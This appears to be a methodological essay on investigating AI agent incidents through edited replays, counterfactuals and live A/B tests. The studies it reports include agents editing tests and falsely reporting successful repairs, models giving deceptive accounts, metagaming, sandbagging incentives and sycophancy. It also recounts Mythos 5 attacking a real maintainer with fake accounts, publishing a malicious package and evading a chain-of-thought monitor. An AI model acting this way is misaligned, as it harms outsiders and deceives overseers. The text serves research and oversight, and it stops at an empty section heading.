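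The investigators first tested whether Kimi had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If it thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes say so when asked what an agent in this position ought to do, but it never did. *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi has a real disposition towards actions that take less effort.

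The investigators then looked for signs that Kimi knew the user would disapprove by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model hiding something should choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after an honest repair, but Kimi did not.

This second result is ambiguous. Kimi may not have known it was doing anything wrong. Or it may have suspected a test, failed to see how the narrow review would help it, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. According to the post, a failed prediction is weak evidence unless the investigator has good reason to think the test would have worked on a guilty model. The investigators therefore describe their case as real laziness without substantial evidence of misalignment, and add that they could easily be wrong.

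Asking what another agent ought to do also has a weakness. Aditya and Gerson studied a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking could read a file containing a secret number. When they continued the run and asked whether reading the file had been legitimate, the model said yes 80% of the time. When they asked about a third party instead, it never said yes. An answer about another agent may therefore show what the model can work out when asked, but not how it saw the matter while acting.

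#### When several causes overlap

Many behaviours have more than one cause. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. Files it was given showed that the company's main client used its product to monitor and target ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the information about the client with mundane material, the model never added a warning, so that information was the trigger. They then wanted to know which aspect of it mattered.

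Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%. Edits aimed at the legal risk, the danger to investors and similar concerns lowered it by roughly 10 points each. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers combined several of these edits. Changing Myanmar to Sweden in the original email didn't affect the rate, but the same change lowered it after the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern. Someone who had tested only one edit at a time would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

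The researchers also changed the recipient. Kimi added the warning in 88% of emails to the board, but only 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. This pattern fits a concern for people with money at stake better than a concern mainly for exposing wrongdoing, which should have led Kimi to warn the regulator more often. However, Kimi may also have had different ideas about what is appropriate to send to each recipient.

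In another of Aditya and Gerson's environments, DeepSeek R1 gave a false account of evaluations that somebody had sabotaged. They explain this by the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, which they had written for it. When they removed sentences from its reasoning, such as those about being the same model, the deception rate fell from 46.9% to 33%. The tendency therefore contributed, but most of the deception remained.

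According to *Model Incrimination*, which covers six such environments, reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. The investigators had no way to check any of their conclusions against the truth, so they relied on agreement between independent experiments, which is reasonable if the experiments do not all share the same fault.

#### Cheating in the open

An experiment similar to the test-editing example shows how two signs of intent can conflict. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a test they could pass only by violating that specification. Kimi K3 did so in 57 of 60 runs. Adding a "guardian" cue, named after the criminological term for someone whose presence discourages an offence, reduced this to 26 of 60, a difference of 52 percentage points (confidence interval about 38 to 65).

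Guardians should matter little to a confused agent, so the fall suggests that Kimi K3 partly understood the rule it was breaking. But in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, it explained the contradiction clearly and asked the team to correct the test, which an agent trying to deceive would be unlikely to do. The cue may simply have reminded it to take the specification seriously.

Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs, with or without the cue. Because the rate could not rise above 100%, no edit could have revealed a feature that encourages cheating.

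### An attack on a real maintainer

The forensic cases so far took place in settings that researchers had built, but the July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute gave investigators a chance to edit a real conversation. In one run of the institute's hacking test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an unrelated open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas" and treated them as characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the attack was a mistake.

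Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long runs, software regularly replaces the earlier part of the context with a summary of the work so far. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information, such as that the maintainer was a real person and that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. When the model continued, another model invented the tool results so that nobody could be harmed.

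With about four of the edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The investigators then added a section to the summary that told it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (confidence interval about 4% to 30%).

Simple confusion about the facts is a poor explanation for this, because the model kept attacking when the facts were in its context and it could state them correctly. But it may not have had them in mind during the attack. A direct question draws attention to the maintainer, whereas an agent working on a task may never consider him. Among the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57%.

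Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something between confusion and intent, which they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such a file. The investigators compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. Some imbalance was likely, since the maintainer was real and sound arguments for that were available. The comparison between models is stronger evidence. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

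The gap between words and actions was not unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because the gap was clear in just three models when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Another test used 100 invented scenarios in which an agent had already failed several times at a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. GPT-5.5 never did, but the reasons it gave for holding back were mostly practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

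The investigators describe their evidence about the cause as indirect. They suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they could not examine the training. They also relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, and some models noticed that the replay was a simulation.

The investigators had the original transcript and the access they needed from Anthropic, and this kind of investigation is impossible without both. METR's team could not rerun the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A company that wants to be able to investigate this way has to save both the messages and the agent's files as they were during the run. It also needs a monitor with few false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of work.

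### How many responses does an edit need?

Mythos 5 attacked in every run from the chosen point, so a few dozen runs were enough to show that the edits had not stopped it. Rare behaviour is far more expensive to study. To compare two versions of a prefix with true rates p₁ and p₂, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

responses to each. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives her 80% power, which is the probability that she will detect the difference if it exists.

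| Rate before the edit | Rate after it | Responses to each version |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 29 |
| 13% | 6.5% | 323 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

The 30 responses that CHIVE draws are about right for the first row. The second row starts from the rate at which Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the type check. In the last row, the developer is looking for a drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. With 47,000 responses to each version, she would expect about 47 cases in the unedited version and 24 in the edited one. To detect a halving of any low rate, she needs enough responses to see about 47 cases in the unedited version.

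If the edit stops the behaviour completely, its effect is easier to detect. With samples of equal size, six cases against none is a statistically significant difference. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 responses to the original, about 8,000 responses to each version give an 80% chance of seeing at least six cases. But the developer doesn't know in advance how strong an edit will be. To test ten explanations when each edit might only halve the rate, she would need 47,000 responses to each of the ten edited versions and 47,000 to the original, or 517,000 in all. That may be practical for a chatbot's short answers, but a single run of a coding agent can take an hour.

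She can often avoid much of this by choosing her prefixes well. If a few contexts carry most of the risk, a case found in the log probably comes from one of them, and she can check by replaying it 30 times, which takes little compute. If the agent edits the test in 12 of the 30 replays, she can study that prefix with small samples, although what she learns may apply only to similar contexts.

Cutting the run after the second failed repair, rather than at the programmer's request, can also raise the rate. Cutting there makes the final decision easier to study, but it can't show why the agent reached that point.

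If the agent doesn't repeat the behaviour in several hundred replays of the recorded case, edits that might reduce it are hard to test. An investigator can still look for edits that make it more common, since about 80 responses to each version would be enough to detect a rise from 0.1% to 10%. This would identify something that can cause the behaviour, though not necessarily what caused it in the recorded run.

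## When does an edited conversation stop being evidence about the real one?

With enough replays, a developer can be confident that an edit changed her agent's behaviour, but she may still be wrong about why. When she deleted the comment saying the expected dates were outdated, the rate of test editing fell from 40% to 9%. But the deletion also shortened the file and changed the text around the failing test, and some edits make a project look less like real work. Her finding from one date function may also not hold for other projects.

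### An edit changes more than its target

*Compared to What?* describes every edit as a compound treatment, because it combines the factor the investigator wants to change with the particular words used to change it. Language models are sensitive to wording. Karvonen and colleagues mention stories whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. If an investigator changes a patient's gender and the model changes its diagnosis, gender may have been the reason, but almost any change to the text might have had the same effect.

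*Compared to What?* addresses this problem by making a second edit that should not matter and using its effect as a baseline. The study swapped all the gendered words in 919 medical exam questions where gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. For the baseline, it reworded one sentence in each original question and left the gender alone. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording. The difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.27), although the 14.9% alone would look like serious gender bias. A model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. The difference of 1.4 points is some evidence of a real effect (p = 0.04), but it is less than a fifth of the 7.4%.

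The rewording has to change as much of the text as the edit does. When the researchers reworded descriptions of patients without changing their meaning, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home if the rewording affected 5% of the tokens, and 14% if it affected 60%. They therefore measure what fraction of the tokens an edit changes and have another model reword the original to the same extent, allowing up to 50 attempts to match each edit.

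They used this baseline to re-examine an earlier study, which had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influence the medical advice models give. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than rewording. All five involved the smaller of two models and "colourful" language, such as exclamations and the word "really". Even these are slightly doubtful, because the colourful versions changed more text than many of the rewordings did.

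CHIVE compares an edit with the unedited prompt, which is not enough to rule out this problem. In the same data, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than repeated responses to one unchanged prompt, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than rewording produced.

Some effects do pass this test. When the researchers swapped the gendered words and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after rewording. They also found a small but clear bias when models judged whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, although this rarely changed the final answer.

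The medical figures count changed answers in either direction. If a rewording makes some contexts riskier and others safer, it can change many answers while leaving the average rate the same. The problem is therefore smaller for a developer who compares average rates over many contexts, but she can't average this way with a single prefix. She can instead write five neutral rewordings of the comment and draw 100 responses to each. If the agent edits the test in 35 to 44 of every 100 responses, the fall to 9 after the deletion is well outside the range that rewording produces. If the rewordings give anything from 8 to 50, she can learn little from the deletion about the effect of the comment's meaning.

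She can also make the same change in several ways. Gemma's mistake about the random-number function disappeared with the neutral names `a` and `b`, and also with `multiplier` and `offset`, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of wording.

The baseline is also imperfect, because nobody can guarantee that a rewording preserves the meaning. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a user's prompt for a light comedy contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the model wrote a story of psychological decline. With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. A careless paraphraser might treat the phrases as equivalent, although "hooked" suggests addiction. Rewordings like this inflate the baseline and can hide a real effect. If an edit has no more effect than rewording, the investigator has failed to distinguish the two but has not shown that the factor doesn't matter.

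### Edits that look like a test

An edit can also introduce a detail that no real user would write. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of groups of coding agents, describes an agent that had to bid for working time with a deadline of zero seconds. The agent reasoned that the scenario was probably a test of whether it would invent a workable bid, and decided to declare an honest zero. If an investigator had set that deadline to find out whether time pressure makes agents dishonest, they would have measured the agent's reaction to an apparent test instead.

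Schoen and Nitishinskaya study this kind of metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026. A model can reason about checks and scoring without deciding whether it is in a test, and it can be wrong about what the grader will reward. If it follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation, it is metagaming even in a conversation with a real user.

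In many of OpenAI's alignment tests, misbehaviour stayed at a similarly high rate or rose during the training of the model o3, while metagaming was frequent. Developers therefore can't assume that metagaming always makes models behave better, or that the misbehaviour they measure is a minimum.

One pair of tests shows how an edit can change the amount of metagaming. Both versions told the model that it was in an evaluation. In one, a score above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform deliberately. In the other, a score below the threshold would block it. As training went on, the model reasoned more about being evaluated, but only in the first version. A difference in behaviour between the two versions could therefore come from the incentive, the amount of metagaming, or both.

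The effect also differs between models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) counted how often models recognised that a prompt was testing their preferences and then chose against the stated grader. This was rare in versions of o3 and much more common in GPT-5.5, but only when the relevant text was in the user's prompt. Suspicion of a test could therefore change two models' behaviour in opposite directions, or change a model's behaviour only when the text appears in a particular part of the context.

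An edited replay can still be evidence about the real conversation because it keeps nearly all of it, and unedited replays look about as realistic to models as real traffic does. Investigators can preserve that realism by deleting text where possible and taking any replacement from real data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) warns that unconstrained edits written by a model often drift from natural data, and it draws its altered cases from the same real datasets as the originals. A developer who needs a different comment could similarly copy one from another programmer's test file. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that how researchers construct edits can change their results, so a report should describe the edits as carefully as the measurements.

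Editing the agent's own earlier turns carries the further risk that the model will notice it would not have written them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, warn that this could undermine many safety experiments. Africa, Souly and colleagues, in *Prefill awareness*, found that the ability to detect such tampering was shallow, inconsistent across models and datasets, and rarely apparent in normal conversation. This is fairly reassuring about experiments on the models they tested, but each new model needs to be checked.

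The developer can also count how many responses mention a possible test. Suppose none do with the original prefix and 4 of 100 do with the edited one. If suspicion affects only the responses that mention it, it can account for at most 4 of the 31 points by which test editing fell. Discarding those four responses would leave 96 that are not comparable with the original 100, because the edit influenced which responses were discarded.

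This count misses any suspicion the model does not write down. In one test, OpenAI found metagaming in 54.9% of o3's responses late in its capabilities training and in 2.7% after its release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down. They also tried changing the model's internal activity to make it treat the situation as more like a test, or less like one. The results were mixed, and in some cases changes in either direction removed the misbehaviour. An investigator who finds no mention of a test therefore cannot rely on this technique to rule out silent suspicion.

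### Causes that back each other up

An edit may have no effect even when it removes a genuine cause. Suppose that in another project two things put pressure on the agent. The programmer has asked for all the tests to pass, and the project's software rejects any change while a test is failing. Either one is enough to lead the agent to edit the test in about 40% of runs. These are invented results for 100 runs of each version:

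| | Software rejects failing tests | Rule removed |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer's request present | 40 | 38 |
| Request deleted | 39 | 5 |

Deleting the request alone lowers the rate by 1 point and removing the rule alone lowers it by 2, so a developer who tried one edit at a time would dismiss both. Making both edits lowers it by 35 points. The interaction, which measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the other, is 40 − 38 − 39 + 5 = −32 points, with a standard error of about 9.

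The remedy is to test suspected causes together. The developer can first remove every feature that might matter and, if the rate falls, put them back one at a time to see which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Deleting a single feature from the original tests only whether the behaviour depends on that feature while all the others remain. In Aditya and Gerson's experiment with the email to investors, the reference to Myanmar seemed irrelevant until the researchers had removed other reasons for concern. Conversely, single edits exaggerate the separate importance of features that work mainly in combination, such as Gemma's two parameter names.

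With ten suspected features, a complete table would have 1,024 cells. Instead, she can randomly delete about half the features in each replay and fit a regression to the results, so that every replay gives her information about all ten. The regression will show that either of two causes can produce the behaviour without the other only if it includes a term for that combination. Deleting many features at once also changes a lot of text, so she needs to compare the results with a baseline in which just as much text is reworded.

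If the developer deletes a comment from a coding agent's recorded context but leaves it in the file, the agent may open the file and read it again. The edit has to cover every place where the agent could find the same information.

### From one conversation to the traffic

Even a well-tested cause may be specific to one context. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that replaced a user's data with a sine wave when it converted code to MATLAB. The investigator tried other prompts and found the same behaviour in other MATLAB tasks but never in R or JavaScript. This is good evidence that MATLAB triggers the behaviour, but it does not establish how often the behaviour affects users, because the investigator chose the extra prompts.

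To estimate an average effect on traffic, the developer first has to define the contexts she wants to average over, for example every run last month in which two repairs failed and the test file contained a comment about outdated values. She takes a random sample of these contexts, applies the same type of edit to each, and calculates

average effect = (1/m) × Σ (rate in context i after the edit − rate in context i before it)

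where m is the number of contexts. If she sampled some kinds of context more heavily than others, she has to weight them accordingly. The contexts should also come from many different projects.

Suppose that deleting the comment lowers the rate from 40% to 10% in one context out of ten, and that the rate is 1% in the others with or without the comment. The true average effect is a fall of 3 points. If the developer can afford 10,000 responses to the original contexts and 10,000 to the edited ones, she can divide them in several ways:

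| Contexts | Responses to each version of a context | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.36 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.24 points |

With ten contexts, she could measure each one precisely, but there is a 35% chance that the comment would matter in none of them. One response to each version of 10,000 contexts gives the best estimate of the average, but she couldn't tell which contexts are affected. A thousand contexts with ten responses each is a reasonable compromise.

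Choosing contexts from recorded incidents gives a much larger estimate. In this example, the affected contexts make up 10% of the traffic but produce 82% of the cases of test editing. If the developer replays only prefixes from recorded cases, she finds an average fall of about 24 points instead of 3. That figure is useful for understanding the incidents, but it badly overstates how much a typical run would change.

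The contexts also have to suit the edit. Deleting a code comment from projects that contain it can show a different average effect from adding it to projects whose programmers had no reason to write it. The researcher should report which effect she measured and how much it varied between contexts.

Gupta and colleagues point out that many studies of emergent misalignment use only about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. Collecting more responses to the same questions would make the rates more precise, but would not show whether the results hold for other questions.

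### Would this very response have been different?

All these experiments estimate rates. After an incident, someone may ask the narrower question of whether this particular run would have left the test alone without the comment. Replaying the edited prefix does not answer this strict counterfactual, because the new response also depends on new random choices.

The two rates limit the answer. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs edit the test with the comment and 9 of 100 do so without it. Even if all nine would also have edited it with the comment, the other 31 of the 40 must have depended on the comment. If the recorded run is typical of those 40, the chance that it would have gone differently without the comment is at least 31/40, or about 78%. It could be as high as 100%, if the nine all come from runs that would have left the test alone with the comment. More replays would make the two rates more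 precise but could not narrow this range.

A narrower answer requires an assumption about how chance works inside the model. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe an existing approach that holds the sampling randomness fixed. A language model gives each possible next token a score. Choosing a token according to the resulting probabilities is equivalent to adding a random number to each score and taking the highest total, provided that the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution:

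next token = the v with the highest value of scoreᵥ(context) + Uᵥ

Uᵥ is the random number for token v. An investigator who changes the context but keeps every Uᵥ the same can attribute any difference in the output to the context. Logs seldom contain these numbers, so she has to infer which values could have produced the recorded tokens and then apply them to the edited context. Many values are possible, so she still gets a range of responses with different probabilities.

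If the agent's only choice were to edit the test or leave it alone, this method would give a 78% chance that the run would have gone differently, because any random numbers that led to an edit without the comment would also lead to one with it. Redrawing the random numbers would instead give 91%, the share of runs without the comment that leave the test alone. Both assumptions reproduce the measured rates exactly, so no number of replays could show which is right.

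Keeping the randomness fixed also helps estimate average effects, because it removes some of the chance differences between two versions. *Compared to What?* treats fixed randomness as a complement to the rewording baseline, since it doesn't account for a model's general sensitivity to wording.

#### Why agents are harder

The method works on tokens, and the same token can mean different things in different contexts. In an example from Pona and colleagues, an agent in an adventure game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The investigator asks what it would have done had it met a lion, but option 2 there is to face the animal. Because the agent chose "2" before, the method raises the probability of "2" in the new scene, and so predicts that an agent that has just been cautious would act recklessly.

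Pona and colleagues therefore apply the reasoning to the meaning of an action. They label the recorded choice as cautious, infer how likely a cautious choice would be in the new scene, and select among the available actions accordingly. This requires only samples from the model, not its internal scores.

In one experiment, researchers altered the internal activity of GPT-2 XL, a small, old model, so that its biographies of men became biographies of women. Ideally, each person's profession would stay the same. The most likely profession changed in 40% of 250 biographies with the token method and in 4% with the researchers' own method. The improvement is large, but their method is designed to preserve the profession, so the result mainly confirms that it works as intended. Nobody can observe the true counterfactual biographies to compare the edited ones with.

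The answer also depends on the categories the investigator chooses. For the test-editing agent, she might label actions as "honest" or "dishonest", or as "edits the test" or "leaves the test alone". If the agent would have hardcoded the expected date instead, its action would still be dishonest under the first pair of labels, but would count as a change under the second. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that suitable categories can be hard to define and that drawing enough samples takes a lot of compute. They tested short texts and single choices in games. In a long coding run, one different command can change every later tool result, so the recorded randomness soon applies to decisions the agent no longer faces.

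A developer who wants to prevent future cases usually needs only the average effect. If she has to assign blame for one incident, the range from 78% to 100% is easier to defend than a single figure that depends on an assumption about the randomness in the model's output.

### When does the evidence justify the word "deception"?

Even if the comment does cause the agent to edit the test and report a successful repair, the developer still does not know whether the agent meant to mislead anyone. An agent that believed the comment and thought it was correcting an outdated value would also stop editing the test when she deleted the comment.

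Gupta and colleagues argue that studies of deception, scheming and similar behaviour often make claims about intent with evidence that covers only what the model did. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

| Level | What it establishes | Example for the test-editing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural (L1) | What the model does in a stated setting, according to a stated evaluator | It changes the test and reports a successful repair in 12 of 30 replays |
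| Functional (L2) | That the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in plausible real use | Programmers who read such reports accept more faulty code |
| Causal-mechanistic (L3) | Why the behaviour occurs | The comment raises the rate, and tests have ruled out other explanations |

The levels correspond to different claims, and a study can provide causal evidence without showing harm to users. Edited replays can provide L3 evidence that a comment influences an agent. A claim that the agent pursues a hidden objective would need different L3 evidence, such as behaviour that changes with the incentives in the way expected of an agent with that objective.

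Gupta and colleagues would keep the word "deception" but ask each study to give it a measurable definition. One definition they suggest is a false statement that increases the model's reward while the model has access to the correct information. This would exclude honest errors caused by missing information, but it could still include cases where an agent has the right information and misunderstands it.

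Labels need scrutiny because people and models can agree on a label even when neither has enough information to apply it correctly. DeceptionBench, a set of test scenarios, reported 97.1% agreement with human raters. When Gupta and colleagues audited it, they found that 18% of the scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge whether an answer was deceptive.

In another check, they trained a small model on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences, and a judge classed 5.88% of its coherent responses as misaligned. This serves the same purpose as the rewording baseline. If a model trained on harmful material shows a similar rate, that is little evidence that the harmful content caused the misalignment.

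Critics may reply that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. Calls for more evidence delayed regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the damage was apparent. Gupta and colleagues agree that early findings can justify action. They consider behavioural evidence enough for monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting, while functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model's use. They think the threshold should depend on the harm from false alarms and missed dangers. They object to presenting uncertain findings as settled, which can divert limited resources and damage the credibility of later warnings. This answers the critics well for precautions that are easy to take. Deciding whether to delay a major release is harder, because decision-makers may have to act on behavioural evidence alone.

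Another reply is that words such as "deception" quickly convey a risk to policymakers and help researchers decide what to look for. Gupta and colleagues accept this, but warn that two studies may use the same word for quite different behaviour. They also accept that exploratory work need not meet the standard for confirming a claim, provided researchers label it as exploratory and later work does not cite it as proof.

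Extra checks also take time, and their value depends on the claim. If an agent gives false reports in 12 of 30 replays and a person has read all 12, scoring the replays again with five more judges would add little. If the developer claims that a new instruction reduces false reports by a tenth, the extra judges would be worth the time, because a small change in the judge's instructions could produce the whole difference.

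## What can be changed on live traffic, and who is able to do it?

An edited replay stops once the agent has responded, because there is no programmer to read the result. To learn how a new instruction works in real use, a developer has to give it to real users in a live experiment, which companies usually call an A/B test.

Suppose she takes 20,000 programmers and, for a random half, adds a rule to the system prompt that forbids the agent to change existing tests. Each programmer does 20 runs in a week. The agent edits tests in 3% of runs without the rule and 2% with it. Because she chose the halves at random, programmers with hard tasks are about equally common in both, as are impatient programmers and those with any trait she has not thought of. She can therefore conclude, without measuring any confounders, that the rule caused the drop.

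She does have to allow for the fact that one programmer's runs resemble each other. Statisticians multiply the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per user and ρ is the correlation between two runs by the same user. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and the standard error of the one-point difference rises from 0.05 to 0.07 points. This hardly matters here. But if her users were a few large companies with 5,000 runs each, the design effect would be about 250, and a million runs would be worth only about 4,000 independent ones.

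### What only users can reveal

A replay can measure how the rule changes the agent's behaviour, but not how programmers respond. Some programmers might get annoyed by a test that still fails and switch it off themselves. If the rule reduces the share of runs in which the agent weakens a test by 1 percentage point, but programmers switch off a test in an extra 0.8% of runs, the share of runs that end with a weakened test falls by only 0.2 points.

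Effects can also build up over many turns. A chatbot that agrees a little too readily may lead a user to state their next opinion more firmly, which gives the chatbot more to agree with. A live experiment captures this whole process because the two groups' conversations can diverge from the first turn.

Randomisation protects the comparison from selection effects only if the developer compares outcomes for all the users she assigned to each group, including those who stopped after one message. If she compares only conversations that reached a twentieth turn, she may bring back a selection effect, because some users may keep talking to a flattering model when they would have left a blunter one.

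Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied such long-term effects with 981 volunteers over four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to one of three kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. This finding is a correlation, despite the randomised design, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may have talked for longer.

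### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example of a live experiment that gave the wrong impression. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

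The update had done well in an A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that such tests give a candidate model to a small number of users and examine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new model, and they may well have, since many people enjoy agreement. But the test didn't measure sycophancy in enough detail to reveal the problem.

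The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers. The A/B test was a poor check on this part of the training because it also measured users' approval, and a model that has learned to earn approval is likely to do well on such a test. Testing more users would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much they liked the model.

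The timing of the measurements mattered too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who asks whether to leave his job may immediately give an enthusiastic yes a good rating, and that rating will not change if he regrets the decision a month later.

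A developer can use a randomised experiment to learn how a change affects the outcomes she measured, but she still has to decide whether those outcomes are the ones that matter. OpenAI could probably have detected the sycophancy problem in the same experiment by having a monitor score both groups' conversations for sycophancy. However, its release process included no specific evaluation for sycophancy, and the results of its other automated behaviour tests looked good.

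After talking to the model, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they had not been explicitly asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI then changed its process so that problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality can block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is hard to quantify. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to offer some models to volunteers in an "alpha" phase before release. Volunteers can describe problems that nobody thought to measure, but they differ from other users, so comparing the two groups would again be confounded.

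### Hidden runs and small releases

A developer can test a new agent on live traffic with a shadow deployment, in which each request goes to both the old and new agents but the user receives only the old agent's response. This is similar to a replay, but the new agent receives current requests and a fresh copy of the repository, so the developer avoids many of the problems of rebuilding an old environment.

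As in any replay, the programmer never reacts to the new agent's work. The developer also has to prevent that agent from using the real tools. If both agents could send email, for example, a customer might receive two different replies to one complaint.

In a canary release, the developer gives the new agent to a small share of users, who see and use its work. If she chooses them at random, the release is a live experiment with groups of unequal size. If she starts with her own employees, she may find faults early, but she cannot attribute differences between employees' and customers' results to the new agent.

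A small release limits the harm from a bad model but also makes rare harm harder to detect. Suppose the developer's service handles ten million responses a day and she gives the new agent to 1% of users. The old agent secretly alters a test in 1 of every 100,000 responses, and the new one does so twice as often. Even with a perfect monitor, she would expect only two cases a day from the new agent, compared with one at the old agent's rate. She would need about 12 days for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, and by then the new agent would have secretly altered about 24 tests.

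A shadow deployment could run the new agent on all ten million requests and would produce about 200 cases in a day without harming anyone's project. But it would need as much computing power as a second full service.

### Harm outside the experiment

An agent whose actions have real effects can harm people who never used it. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the software had left the connection open. These were tests with a faulty setup, not experiments on users, but they show what can happen when nobody has isolated an agent's tools.

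Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The owners of those systems had no part in the exercise, and no consent form for Anthropic's users could have covered them.

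A developer who plans to end a live experiment when a monitor raises an alarm may not be able to stop it in time. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught them, but those that read the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. An alarm after the event would have come too late anyway for the companies that installed the package.

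Chat products can also cause harm that is harder to trace. Some people in the GPT-4o test may have acted on bad advice, and OpenAI acknowledges that sycophancy raises concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. A developer who suspects this kind of harm should first look for it in replays, where nobody will act on the advice.

### When one user's treatment reaches another

A simple comparison of two groups assumes that each user's outcome depends only on the version she receives. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. This assumption often fails when people share a project.

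Suppose two programmers share a repository, and only one has the agent with the rule against changing tests. Her agent leaves a failing test alone. Her colleague's agent then runs into the failure and edits the test, which it would not have needed to do if the first agent had already edited it. Across many such pairs, the rate of test edits without the rule might rise from 5% to 6%, while the rate with it is 2%. The experiment would then show a fall of 4 points, although giving everyone the rule might lower the rate by only 3.

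The developer can reduce the problem by assigning everyone in a company or repository to the same version. This leaves fewer independent units, and the design effect is larger because people in the same company do similar work. Information can still pass between the groups. For example, a programmer may post a workaround for the new rule online, where users in both groups can read it.

### Consent and privacy

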